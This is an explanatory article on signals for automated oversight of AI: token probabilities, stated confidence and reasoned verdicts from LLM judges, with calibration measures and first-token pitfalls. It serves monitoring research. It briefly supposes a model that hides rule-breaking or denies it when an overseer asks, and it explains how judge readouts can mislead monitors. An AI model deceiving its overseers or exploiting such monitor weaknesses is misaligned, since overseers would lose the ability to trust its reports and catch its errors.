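# Token probabilities, stated confidence and reasoned verdicts as signals for automated oversight

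## What are the three signals, and what is an overseer trying to learn from them?

Automated oversight is the use of AI models to check the work of AI models. A language model may grade another model's answers, flag unsafe text, or review the actions of an agent (a model that carries out tasks by running commands and using software tools). People cannot read everything these systems produce, so they read a sample and leave the rest to a model. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) lists content moderation, recruitment, summarisation and scientific peer review among the fields where language models already do this work.

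Three entries in OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) illustrate the range of automated oversight. In June, the company began returning moderation scores for a model's input and output along with the reply. In September, it released GPT-6 Astra with a monitor that checks agents' work for signs of misalignment and can stop a conversation for review. Since the end of October, developers have been able to let a model approve or deny an agent's requests to use tools, based on the intent of the conversation and the risk.

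A language model in this role is a judge, and the model whose work it assesses is the evaluated model. The overseer, whether a person or a company's software, wants to learn from the judge whether the work is good and whether the judge is right about that in the case at hand. A bare "yes" gives only the judge's answer to the first question. An overseer who also knows which verdicts are doubtful can send those to a person and let the others through. *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* (2026) describes this practice at the document company Box, where a model classifies business documents and chooses the next step for each, and people review the cases where its confidence is lower.

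An overseer can look for that second piece of information in the probabilities the judge gives to answer words such as "yes" and "no", the confidence it states, or the verdict it writes after reasoning. A readout is a rule for turning a model's output or internal numbers into a judgement.

### From logits to a word

Suppose a model is asked how many positive whole numbers below 100 are divisible by 3 or by 5. It counts 33 multiples of 3 and 19 multiples of 5, adds them, and answers 52. An overseer shows the problem and the solution to a judge and asks whether the solution is correct, yes or no.

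The judge reads and writes text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. Before it writes each token, it computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function named softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, give it in this form, where zᵢ is the logit of token i and T is a setting known as the temperature:

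P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the results add up to 1. Suppose the judge gives "Yes" a logit of 3.2 and "No" a logit of 2.5, and scores all other tokens so low that their combined share is negligible. At T = 1 the exponentials are about 24.5 and 12.2, so "Yes" gets a probability of 0.67 and "No" gets 0.33. These probabilities depend only on the gap of 0.7 between the two logits, so adding the same amount to both would not change them.

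The software then samples a token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again to get the next token. At T = 1 this judge would write "Yes" about two times in three. A lower temperature widens the gap between the logits, which favours the leading token. At T = 0.5 the judge would write "Yes" about four times in five, and as T approaches zero that share approaches 100%.

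Interfaces that expose these numbers usually return their natural logarithms, or logprobs, which here are about −0.40 for "Yes" and −1.10 for "No". Chauvin and colleagues define logprobs at T = 1, so the sampling temperature does not alter them. Logprobs still vary between identical requests, so a small difference between two readings can be noise. When Chauvin and colleagues sent GPT-4.1 the single-letter prompt "x" over two weeks, the logprob of a given token drifted around its average, because a request shares hardware with other requests and successive requests may go to different machines.

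### One judge, three answers

The first readout uses the token probabilities at the verdict position, the place in the text where the token carrying the verdict appears. Here the judge's P(yes), the share of "yes" in the total probability on "yes" and "no", is 0.67. This favours accepting the solution, but with considerable uncertainty. An overseer who saw only the sampled word would miss that uncertainty, because a "Yes" with a probability of 0.67 looks the same as a "Yes" with 0.99.

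Now the overseer asks the judge how sure it is, as a percentage, that the solution is correct, and the judge writes "90% confident". This is a stated confidence, which anyone who can read the reply can collect. Qi and colleagues collected theirs by adding a field for a number from 0 to 100 to the judge's output form. The stated 90% can differ from the earlier probability of 0.67 without any malfunction, because the judge generated "90" as text, token by token, from a fresh set of logits and in answer to a different question. No step in the computation copies the earlier probability into the sentence. Researchers have to measure whether training makes the two numbers agree.

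Finally, the overseer asks the judge to work through the solution before answering. The judge writes that the solution has counted the six numbers divisible by both 3 and 5 (15, 30, 45, 60, 75 and 90) twice, and that the right total is 46. It then answers "No". This is a reasoned verdict, and in this invented case it is correct.

The judge changed its answer because it computed new logits from a longer text, which now included its own written steps. An overseer could read token probabilities at this later position too, and would probably find P(yes) close to zero. So a report that a judge "gave 0.67" is incomplete unless it states where in the text the overseer read that probability. The reasoned verdict is a single word with no degree of confidence attached, but a reader can check the steps written before it. Qi and colleagues' method VERDI, for instance, scores how well those steps agree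 with the verdict.

### Whose work, and who knows the truth?

The arithmetic problem is an example of the easiest setting, in which a judge assesses another model's output. The right answer is 46 regardless of any model's output, so an overseer with an answer key can count the judge's errors. Many real tasks have no answer key, but researchers can usually build a test set by having people label some cases.

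If the judge had instead produced the answer 52 itself, the key would be the same, but the check would be less independent, because whatever led the model to add the two counts might also lead it to approve the sum. The signal can still help an overseer decide when to accept a model's answer, when to ask again and when to pass the question to someone else.

An overseer may also ask a model about its own conduct or state, such as whether it ran the tests it reports as passed, whether it looked at the answer key, or whether it is pursuing an aim the user did not set. Activity logs can settle the first two questions if someone kept them, but there may be no record for the third. The model is now judging itself, and its training may have rewarded one particular answer regardless of the facts. A low P(yes) on "did you break the rules?" fits equally well with a model that kept them, one that has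 picked up a habit of denial, or one that is hiding something. Good results on arithmetic are weak grounds for trusting the same readout on these questions. To test it, researchers need cases where they know the truth in advance, for example because they instructed the model to break a rule and then asked it about that.

### How to tell whether a signal is any good

Calibration is how closely a judge's probabilities match how often its judgements are right. If a judge gives P(yes) = 0.67 to each of 100 solutions and 67 of them are correct, it is well calibrated at that level. If only 50 are correct, it is overconfident.

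The probabilities a model gives can be far from its actual accuracy. In *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages*, Islam (2026) had Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe, sort customers' messages into 77 kinds of request. Answers to which Jev gave a probability of 1.0 were right 97.5% of the time. Those at 0.6 to 0.7 were right only 44% of the time, so an overseer who took these lower probabilities at face value would have greatly overestimated the answers' accuracy. Fitting a single temperature correction on 50 labelled messages cut the calibration error by a third.

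AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one. Suppose a judge examines five solutions, with a wrong solution as the positive case and the probability of "no" as the score. The two wrong solutions get 0.8 and 0.4, and the three correct ones get 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. Of the six pairs of one wrong and one correct solution, the wrong one scores higher in all but one, 0.4 against 0.5. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or 0.83, while guessing would give 0.5. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving them all would leave it at 0.83 but change the calibration. A judge can therefore rank solutions well and still give misleading probabilities.

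Overseers who review agents mostly face rare events, so recall at a fixed false-positive rate is often more practical for them than AUROC. Suppose 20 of 10,000 agent actions are harmful. The overseer accepts false alarms on 1% of the harmless actions, or about 100, and sets the threshold on the judge's score accordingly. If 12 of the 20 harmful actions score above that threshold, recall is 60%, and people have to read about 112 flagged actions to find those 12. AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, including many that would flag more actions than people could review, so a judge can have a respectable AUROC but poor recall at the threshold the overseer would use.

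How to interpret any of these measures depends on whether the researcher counts bad work as the positive case, as in the examples above, or the judge's own mistakes. For example, a P(yes) of 0.03 is a strong sign that the solution is bad and, if the judge is competent, that the verdict is reliable. A P(yes) of 0.5 is little evidence about the solution either way, but it is a reason to recheck the verdict. Qi and colleagues measure how well a signal picks out the judge's mistakes, so their figures can't be compared directly with those of a study that counts bad solutions.

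### Who can read the probabilities

Anyone who can read a model's reply can use a stated confidence or a reasoned verdict, but token probabilities require further access to the model. With an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone may download, the overseer runs the computation and sees every logit, including those for words the model never wrote. In *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) used this access to measure how strongly open-weight models favoured a fixed action, token by token, as the evidence in the prompt changed. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, they used a forced-choice question instead, and only GPT-4o-mini's answers separated strong support from weak.

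Commercial interfaces return less. Those that offer logprobs typically give the value for each token of the reply and for a few of the most likely alternatives. In 2025 Chauvin and colleagues tested the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers, and found that 23% returned between 5 and 20 logprobs per token. These included all the available models from xAI, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 series, and open-weight families such as Qwen, Llama and Mistral. Providers have some reason to be cautious, because earlier researchers used logprobs to reconstruct hidden prompts and to extract details of a model's internal design.

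According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove any request for logprobs unless they set the reasoning effort to "none", which turns off the mode in which a model works through a problem before it replies. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna accept that setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not, so their token probabilities are unavailable. An overseer can sometimes get both a reasoned verdict and token probabilities by having a model write its analysis as ordinary text with the reasoning mode off. In tests on GPT-4.1-mini, Qi and colleagues paired a written analysis with the logprob of the final verdict.

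Models that officially support logprobs have not always returned usable ones. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a 2026 thread on OpenAI's forum, developers found that GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned the logprob of the chosen token but produced a server error when asked for two or more alternatives. One of them later found the error fixed on GPT-5.4. Without those alternatives, an overseer that sees a probability of 0.67 for "Yes" cannot tell how much of the remaining 0.33 belongs to "No" and how much to other words. Another developer, in *GPT-5.1/5.2*, got an empty list of logprobs whenever the model had to answer in a fixed data format, which many automated judges use for their verdicts.

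Anthropic offered no logprobs for any version of Claude as of March 2026, according to Qi and colleagues. In *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, a thread on Google's developer forum, Jiri_Podivin reported that Gemini rejected a request for logprobs sent in OpenAI's format, and a reply confirmed that logprobs were not supported that way. The thread does not establish whether Gemini provides them through Google's own request format.

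Several companies have begun to sell probabilities as a product. OpenAI made its Decisions API generally available on October 22, 2026 (*Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API*, 2026). A developer submits text or an image with a question that has a limited set of answers. For a yes-or-no question, the API returns an estimated probability that the answer is yes. Willison (2026), in *llm-openai-decisions 0.1a0*, asked whether a photograph of two pelicans contained any mammals and received 0.0. The monitoring company Datadog uses the service to score the risk of commands that agents write. Google's Gemini Decision 1 also returns a probability (Levin, *Jev-Style Decision Models in MySQL with vsql-ai*, 2026).

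These services give overseers a number even where the provider does not expose its strongest models' numbers, but the number comes from a different model, and the overseer still has to choose a cutoff. Husain and Saha (2026), in *How To Use Decision Models for Evals*, saw people apply the default of 0.50 without checking whether it suited their task. OpenAI advises developers to set cutoffs using their own labelled examples. A cutoff that once held false alarms to 1% may no longer do so if the model behind an endpoint changes. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 commercial endpoints every hour for more than four months and detected likely model changes about 2.2 times a year per endpoint at the provider Fireworks and 0.8 times at Chutes.

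## How is a verdict read from token probabilities, and when does the first token mislead?

An overseer with access to a judge's logprobs still has to turn them into a judgement. The first step is to fix the exact prompt, including the permitted answers and any text that the software adds around the question, because every earlier token affects the logits that follow. The overseer then finds the verdict position and sorts the tokens there into those that mean "yes", those that mean "no" and everything else. If q(v) is the probability of token v, then:

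P(yes) = Σ q(v) over "yes" tokens / [Σ q(v) over "yes" tokens + Σ q(v) over "no" tokens]

Suppose a judge gives "Yes" a probability of 0.52, "yes" 0.08, "No" 0.28 and "no" 0.02, with the remaining 0.10 spread over other tokens. The two spellings of yes total 0.60 and the two spellings of no total 0.30, so P(yes) = 0.60/0.90 = 0.67.

The log-odds express the same comparison on another scale:

log-odds = ln[P(yes) / P(no)] = ln(0.60/0.30) = 0.69

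Log-odds of zero mean that "yes" and "no" are equally likely, and positive log-odds favour "yes". When each answer has only one token, the log-odds at T = 1 equal the "yes" logit minus the "no" logit, because the softmax denominator cancels. The judge that gave "Yes" a logit of 3.2 and "No" a logit of 2.5 therefore had log-odds of 0.7.

Log-odds put cases in the same order as P(yes), so switching between them leaves the AUROC unchanged, but log-odds make differences near the ends of the scale easier to see. Probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999 look almost the same, but their log-odds are 4.6 and 6.9. Many judgements fall near the ends of the scale. In *Auditing the Judge* (Gulati and Wunder, 2026), three open-weight models of 7 to 12 billion parameters assessed their own solutions to problems from the mathematics benchmarks GSM8K and MATH. Depending on the model and benchmark, 68% to 96% of the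 P(yes) values were within 0.02 of 0 or 1.

Their results also show that an overseer loses information by keeping only the judge's written verdict. For Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, P(yes) separated correct from incorrect solutions with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.58 for the written verdict alone. P(yes) had the higher AUROC in all six combinations of model and benchmark, by about 0.15 to 0.29.

The formula ignores the probability on other words, which does little harm when that probability is 0.10. But a judge that gave "yes" 0.006 and "no" 0.003 would also get a P(yes) of 0.67, even though it would write something else 99% of the time. An overseer who records only the ratio cannot tell the two judges apart.

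### Finding the tokens that carry the verdict

A tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, often has separate entries for "Yes", "yes" and " Yes" with a leading space. Leaving some of them out of the total for yes can reverse a verdict. If "Yes" has probability 0.30, "yes" has 0.28 and "No" has 0.38, the most likely single token is "No", but the two forms of yes add up to 0.58.

Matching verdict tokens too loosely brings in unrelated words. Gulati and Wunder found that a naive prefix rule for "no" matched 765 tokens in the vocabulary of Google's Gemma 3, including " not" and " November". In their experiments, however, prefix matching and exact matching gave AUROCs within about 0.001 of each other, because the real verdict tokens held nearly all the probability. For the same reason, they lost almost nothing when they simulated a commercial interface that returns only the 20 most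 likely tokens.

*Mind the Gap* (2025) tested whether multiple-choice results change when the space before the answer letter is tokenized together with the letter or separately. Tokenizing them together raised accuracy for every model tested and improved calibration for most of them. It also changed the top-ranked model on the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU from Llama 3.1 70B to Qwen 2.5 72B.

The first token can also mislead when two answers share it. Suppose the permitted verdicts are "Safe", "Unsafe" and "Unclear", and the tokenizer splits the last two into "Un" plus a second piece. If "Un" has a probability of 0.70, that is the combined probability of both verdicts. To separate them, the overseer must also read the probabilities at the next position. If "safe" has 0.90 after "Un" and "clear" has 0.10, then "Unsafe" has a probability of 0.70 × 0.90 = 0.63 and "Unclear" has 0.70 × 0.10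 = 0.07. It is simpler to choose answers whose first tokens differ. Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, did so for safety monitors that answer APPROVE or REFUSE, after checking each model's tokenizer.

The verdict may also appear later than the overseer expects. In *Look at the Text*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) found that Llama 2 models always began their replies with a space token and that Gemma usually began by repeating "Answer:". So they read the probabilities at the second token for Llama 2 and the third for Gemma.

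Xu (2026) ran into several of these difficulties in *Cherry-pick Override*, using judges that decided whether evidence supported a claim, refuted it, conflicted or was insufficient. Xu first asked for a single letter, hoping to see how probable the other verdicts had been. The letter was not always the first token. When it was, the next most likely tokens were punctuation and fragments of text, while the other three letters had logprobs between −24 and −30, or probabilities below one in ten billion. Xu then let the judges reply in their usual structured format and read the probabilities where the verdict began. The alternatives there were the other verdict words, but the judges had already written out their reasoning, and the chosen verdict had a probability of almost exactly 1.

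Getting token probabilities can require switching to another service, which can change the judge's verdicts. The service that Xu normally used for the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b did not return logprobs, so Xu ran the same prompts through another one. The two services gave different verdicts on 62 of 279 cases, even with the same model identifier and the most likely token chosen at every step. A judge's error rate measured on one service may therefore not apply to probabilities read on another.

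### From yes or no to a rating

Many judges rate a response on a scale, such as 1 to 5, instead of accepting or rejecting it. The overseer can then read the probability of each number and compute the expected score:

expected score = Σ k · p(k)

Here k runs over the permitted scores and p(k) is the probability of score k, normalised so that these probabilities add up to 1. If "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0, the expected score is P(yes).

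Suppose a judge rates two responses and gives no probability to scores of 1 or 2:

| Response | p(3) | p(4) | p(5) | Most likely score | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 4 | 3.85 |
| Second | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 4 | 4.30 |

An overseer who reads only the most likely score (the mode) sees a tie. The expected score (the mean) is higher for the second response because the judge gave it a much higher probability of a 5.

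Liu and colleagues popularized this average in 2023 with G-Eval, a method for grading machine-written text with GPT-4. On a scale of 1 to 5, one number such as 3 often dominated the ratings. Models also tended to give whole numbers even when the prompt asked for decimals, so many texts of different quality tied. Weighting each score by its probability broke those ties.

The formula is still in use. *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026) takes the expected score as the judge's rating and also measures how closely the distribution matches a target. A target of 3.7, for example, becomes a probability of 0.3 on a score of 3 and 0.7 on a score of 4. The second measurement is useful because different distributions can have the same expected score. A judge certain of a 3 and a judge split evenly between 1 and 5 both have an expected score of 3, but an overseer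 might want a person to look at the second case.

Scores on a numeric scale can also share a first token. If a tokenizer splits "10" into "1" and "0", the best and worst scores on a scale of 1 to 10 both start with "1", so the first token cannot distinguish them. A scale of 1 to 9 avoids this.

### Does the mean beat the most likely score?

*G-Eval* recommended the mean without comparing it with the mode. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the two using GPT-4o and three open-weight judges of 7 or 8 billion parameters. The judges evaluated pairs of responses for which people had already identified the better one. Depending on the test, they scored each response separately from 1 to 9, scored both in one prompt, or named the better response. A correct choice earned one point and a tie half a point.

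The mean was more accurate than the mode in 92 of 120 comparisons. These are the results for separate scoring on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 response pairs:

| Judge | Reasoning first? | Accuracy with the mode | Accuracy with the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 85.1% | 87.4% |
| GPT-4o | No | 84.0% | 88.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | 69.6% | 72.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | 72.2% | 79.3% |

Most of the mean's gain over the most likely score comes from ties. Without reasoning, Llama's most likely scores tied on 35% of the pairs. On those pairs the mean picked the better response 69% of the time, whereas a tie counts as 50%. That adds 0.35 × 19, or about 6.7 points of the 7.1-point difference. For GPT-4o, the same calculation gives 3.7 of the 4.0 points. The mean therefore helps an overseer mainly in ranking responses whose most likely scores tie.

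Extending the scale to 99 points did not remove the need for probabilities in Wang, Zhang and Choi's test. GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on 20% of pairs, up from 17% on the shorter scale, and their accuracy fell by 2.3 points.

Reasoning reduced the mean's advantage over the mode. When the judges wrote a brief explanation before scoring, their probabilities were concentrated on fewer scores, so the mean and the mode usually gave similar answers. On a 0 to 1 scale, the average standard deviation of GPT-4o's separate scores on RewardBench was 0.10 without an explanation and 0.04 with one. In the tests that used scores, the mean was more accurate without reasoning than with it in 30 of 40 comparisons.

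The smaller judges, however, often depended on reasoning when they had to name the better response directly. Prometheus-2-7B, a model built for grading, fell from 75.4% to 33.4% on the MT-Bench benchmark when it gave no explanation. Wang, Zhang and Choi tried only one prompt design for reasoning in each setting, and the explanations were short. Their results support using the mean when probabilities are available, but they are weak evidence about judges trained to reason at length.

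### When the first token is not an answer

Everything so far assumes that the judge begins its response with a verdict. A chat model may instead begin with "Sure", repeat the question, start working through the problem or refuse to answer. An overseer can still pick whichever permitted answer has the highest probability at the first position. This is a forced read, because it produces an answer even when the model would have written something else.

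Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, measured how often the most likely option letter at the first token (the forced read) differs from the option the model chooses in its text. They gave six chat models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families 414 survey questions about public issues, each with its options in ten different orders. A separate classifier extracted the chosen option from each text reply and matched human labels 99% of the time.

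Llama-2-7B's first token and text disagreed on 66.2% of the questions, and Llama-2-70B's on 13.3%. Refusals accounted for many, but not all, of the mismatches. Instructing the models to start with a single letter reduced the mismatches for five of the six models but did not eliminate them. Showing the models an example of the format often made the mismatches more frequent. When the example ended in "Answer: C", the forced read for Llama-2-70B returned C about 85% of the time, largely because the model copied the example. The choices in its text were spread much more evenly.

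The mismatch also affected questions with known answers. On MMLU, Llama-2-7B scored 41.0% when the researchers graded its text and 34.9% when they used its first-token probabilities. The model refused every question in the "moral scenarios" subject, but the first-token method still recorded an answer to each. An overseer using this method would miss a refusal, which may be the most important thing about a reply.

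In their follow-up, Wang, Hu and colleagues tested whether text answers were also steadier than first-token answers when they introduced typing errors, swapped words or reordered the options. Text answers were steadier for models whose first token and text often disagreed. For Gemma-7B, the two disagreed 56.8% of the time, and accuracy on MMLU was 30.2% by first token and 50.8% by text. For Mistral-7B, they disagreed only 10.2% of the time, accuracy was nearly the same for both, and text answers were no steadier. First-token probabilities can therefore work well, provided the model starts with its answer.

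These models are old, but newer ones behave similarly when the prompt leaves them free to choose a format. In *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025) had people identify the intended answer in 1,000 replies from eight models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They measured agreement with these human readings using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance matches, on a scale where 100 is perfect. Agreement for first-token readings fell from 94.1 when the prompt required an answer format to 74.7 when it didn't. For the best program for extracting answers from the text, it fell only from 98.4 to 95.8.

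### What a forced read does to a judge

In *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) examined the same readout in models that judge others' answers instead of answering multiple-choice questions themselves. The judges were Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini. They compared two responses to an instruction, using 620 pairs from JudgeBench, a collection of technical questions, and 419 from LLMBar, which contains shorter instruction-following tasks. Each pair appeared in both orders. The prompt ended by asking for exactly one character, such as X for the response shown first and Y for the second.

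For each pair, the researchers compared a forced read of the first token with the verdict in the text the judge then wrote. They allowed up to 500 tokens and tried again with 1,500 if they found no verdict. They turned off Qwen3's separate reasoning mode, so no instruction or setting encouraged the judges to give long answers.

On JudgeBench, the Qwen3 judges nevertheless failed to begin with a verdict in at least one of the two response orders for 12% to 49% of the pairs, compared with less than 3% for Llama and Phi. The table gives the main JudgeBench results. A flip means that the judge preferred a different response after the two swapped places. The last column uses the first token when the judge began with a verdict and the written verdict otherwise.

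| Judge | Verdict tokens | Pairs where the judge led with a verdict | Flips with a forced read | Flips when generating where needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | X/Y | 99.8% | 58.2% | 58.2% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | X/Y | 97.1% | 54.4% | 54.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | X/Y | 88.5% | 65.8% | 59.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1/2 | 67.6% | 90.5% | 78.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | X/Y | 66.3% | 87.5% | 78.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | A/B | 66.1% | 84.7% | 70.0% |
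| Qwen3-8B | X/Y | 50.6% | 73.1% | 51.1% |

The difference comes entirely from the pairs where the judge did not begin with a verdict. Villuri and colleagues pooled 924 such pairs and found that the forced read flipped on 89.7% of them and the written verdict on 47.5%. The written verdicts were also unstable, but the forced read made the judges look almost completely dependent on order.

With two answers, X and Y, a flip means that the readout chose the same position in both orders, and so a different response each time. Of the 829 pairs on which the forced read flipped, 827 chose the first position both times. The judges were about to write some other word, and the small probabilities left on X and Y carried almost no information about the responses, so comparing them mostly revealed a fixed preference for the first position.

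Accuracy changed much less. In seven of ten combinations of judge, benchmark and verdict tokens, the two readouts were within one percentage point of each other, and the largest gap was 6.7 points. When a readout picks the first response in both orders of a pair, it is right once and wrong once, so it scores 50% on such pairs. The written verdicts were also near chance on those pairs, so replacing one readout with the other had little effect on overall accuracy. An overseer who checked only accuracy would probably miss the problem, while one who audited the judge for position bias, its preference for a place in the prompt, would greatly overestimate that bias.

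A smaller error remains even when the first token is a valid verdict. A judge may open with X, discuss both responses and then conclude that Y is better. Villuri and colleagues checked 300 pairs per judge where the first token was a verdict. Among the replies with a readable conclusion, Qwen3-4B contradicted its opening letter in 5.5%, Phi-3.5-mini in 5.4%, Qwen3-8B in 2.8% and Llama-3.1-8B in none. Phi almost always opened with a verdict, so a judge that does this consistently may still reverse itself.

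The evidence for the slot lock comes from one model family. Phi contributed only 18 pairs without a leading verdict and Llama only one, too few to show whether a forced read would behave the same way in those models. All the judges had at most 8 billion parameters, and the task was always a choice between two responses. A yes-or-no question has no slots to swap, so a forced read there might instead reflect a habitual preference for one word.

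The practice is common. Some evaluation software scores only the permitted answers and never checks what the model would have written. Constrained decoding, which blocks every token outside a permitted format, has the same effect when the verdict comes first. The widely used benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0 computes its main result from the logprobs of a single output token. Villuri and colleagues did not find a published estimate of position bias that relied on a forced read, so their result is a warning about the method and does not overturn a particular estimate.

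### Getting a usable verdict

One remedy is to write the start of the judge's reply for it, so that a verdict is the natural next token. Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, tested this on eight models and a range of multiple-choice benchmarks. They began each reply with "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:" and read the next token.

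With the prefilled opening, the share of MMLU replies whose most likely next token was a valid option rose from 9.5% to 99.3% for Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 10.7% to 41.2% for Phi-4. Average accuracy improved for every model, by 1.8 to 25.9 points, and calibration generally improved too. Instructing the models to answer only with an option was less reliable. On one set of science questions, the instruction lowered Llama's accuracy from 90.2% to 78.7%, while the prefilled opening raised it to 94.7%.

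The prefilled opening also helps when the first token is a valid letter but not an answer, like the "A" in "A possible answer could be C". But this evidence concerns models answering questions, and Villuri and colleagues did not test prefilling on their judges. A judge that would otherwise have worked through a technical problem may, when prefilled, produce a clean X or Y without being any better at identifying the better response. To find out, researchers would have to compare the prefilled verdicts with both the judge's written conclusions and the correct answers. Prefilling also requires an interface that lets the overseer start the reply.

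Another option is to generate text only when the first token is not a verdict. Villuri and colleagues tested this on their judges and needed written answers for 1,678 of 11,596 presentations, which avoided 85.5% of the generation. The reduction ranged from 58.9% for the judge that most often began with other words to 100% for one that always began with a verdict. This procedure removes the forced reads, but it still accepts opening letters that the judge would have contradicted later in its answer. In their samples, up to 5.5% of the accepted first-token verdicts did not match the judge's conclusion.

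Generating every answer avoids that error but takes more compute, and the overseer still has to extract the verdict correctly. Even with a limit of 1,500 tokens, 88 presentations in the experiment produced no readable verdict. The smallest Qwen3 model often reached the limit without a conclusion, and the second attempt recovered only 54% of its missing verdicts.

Villuri and colleagues also recommend that researchers report how often a judge begins its answer with a verdict, together with the readout and the verdict tokens they used. Checking the first token takes one run of the model per prompt and needs no labelled answers. The rate varies with the model, the task and the option labels, so overseers have to measure it on their own setup. Qwen3-8B began with a verdict on 50.6% of JudgeBench pairs when the options were X and Y, on 67.6% when they were 1 and 2, and on every LLMBar pair. Llama-3.1-8B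 did so on 99.8% of JudgeBench pairs, but gave a valid first token on only 9.5% of the multiple-choice questions that Cappelletti and colleagues took from MMLU. A high rate means that few reads are forced, but the overseer still has to let the judge finish a sample of its answers to learn how often it later contradicts its first token.

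## Is the probability of "yes" a degree of belief?

A language model acting as a judge produces a probability for "yes" by predicting the next token. A probability of 0.67 could mean that the judge is 67% sure the solution is correct, a degree of confidence that philosophers call a credence. It could also reflect how often similar texts continue with "yes", or which answers the developer rewarded in training.

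*Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2026) uses a biased coin to distinguish three things P(yes) could reflect. Suppose a prompt states that a coin lands heads 70% of the time and asks whether the next toss will be heads. If P(yes) is a credence, it should be 0.70. If it follows patterns in text, it might be 0.85, because language models tend to favour heads even when the prompt describes a fair coin. If training rewarded correct guesses, it should approach 1, because "yes" is the better guess on every toss.

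The two main stages of training push P(yes) towards different values. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If "yes" is right with probability p and the model gives it probability q, the expected score is:

p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

This is highest when q = p, so a model that read enough faithful reports of tosses would learn 0.70. In post-training, developers teach the model to follow instructions and reward it for good answers. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong one nothing, the expected reward is:

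pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

For this coin, a model that always answers "yes" (q = 1) gets a reward of 0.70, while a model whose probabilities match the coin (q = 0.70) gets 0.58.

### Asking a model whether its own answer is true

The best-known evidence for reading the probability as a belief comes from Anthropic. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) showed a model a question with a proposed answer, asked whether the answer was (A) True or (B) False, and read the probabilities of the two letters. They called the result P(True), which works the same way as P(yes).

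Their largest model had 52 billion parameters and no post-training. On answers taken from existing multiple-choice tests, its P(True) was well calibrated except near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident. When the model judged its own answers to trivia, arithmetic and programming questions without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 0.5. With 20 examples, calibration was reasonable, and answers that scored above 0.5 were correct much more often than the model's answers overall. Showing the model five of its own attempts at a question also helped, mainly when the answers were short.

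Kadavath and colleagues argue that if a model's True/False responses beat chance, and especially if they are calibrated, then P(True) indicates whether the model believes the answer. Calibration alone would be weak support, because a judge that gave 0.70 to every solution in a set where 70% were correct would be perfectly calibrated without telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. P(True) also separated right answers from wrong ones on several kinds of task, which is stronger evidence.

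Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, point out that a model might produce calibrated numbers by imitating a calibrated person. They think it plausible that language models have degrees of belief but find the evidence inconclusive. Even if models have them, the usual ways of measuring them, including the probability of "True", may not be reliable. Whether the numbers reflect degrees of belief matters little to an overseer who is sorting arithmetic solutions and can check the results against an answer key, but it matters more to one who wants to use the same measure on questions that have no key, such as what a model is aiming at.

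Kadavath and colleagues also briefly tested models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards replies people prefer. These models looked badly calibrated, but dividing their logits by a temperature of 2.5 largely corrected this on three evaluations. At that temperature, a probability of 0.99 becomes 0.86. The researchers warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might cause distortions that no temperature could correct.

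More recent results are mixed. Fitting a temperature removed only a third of Jev's calibration error in Islam's test. In Gulati and Wunder's study, the P(yes) values ranked solutions fairly well despite crowding near 0 and 1. Both studies examined finished models, so they don't show how much of the miscalibration came from post-training. They suggest that an overseer can trust the order of the probabilities more than their values.

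### Why a good answer can be a bad estimate

Wagner and Abend argue that overseers should not expect a model's token probabilities to match the probability that its answers are correct. Their main premise is that an instruction-following model's task is to give the best response. When the facts are uncertain, the best response is the most likely option every time, so the probability of giving that answer should exceed the probability that it is correct. The two would match only if the model's estimate were accurate and the model picked its answers at random in proportion to that estimate, which would make it right less often. They therefore call it a "category error" to treat this overconfidence as a failure of calibration.

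Using a model without post-training would not solve the problem, because text is a biased record of the world. Language models have tended to describe bananas as green, presumably because writers seldom mention that a banana is yellow. Wagner and Abend recommend asking the model to state a probability instead, because the accurate response is then the probability itself. They acknowledge that these stated probabilities are often poorly calibrated too, and what the model bases them on is a separate question.

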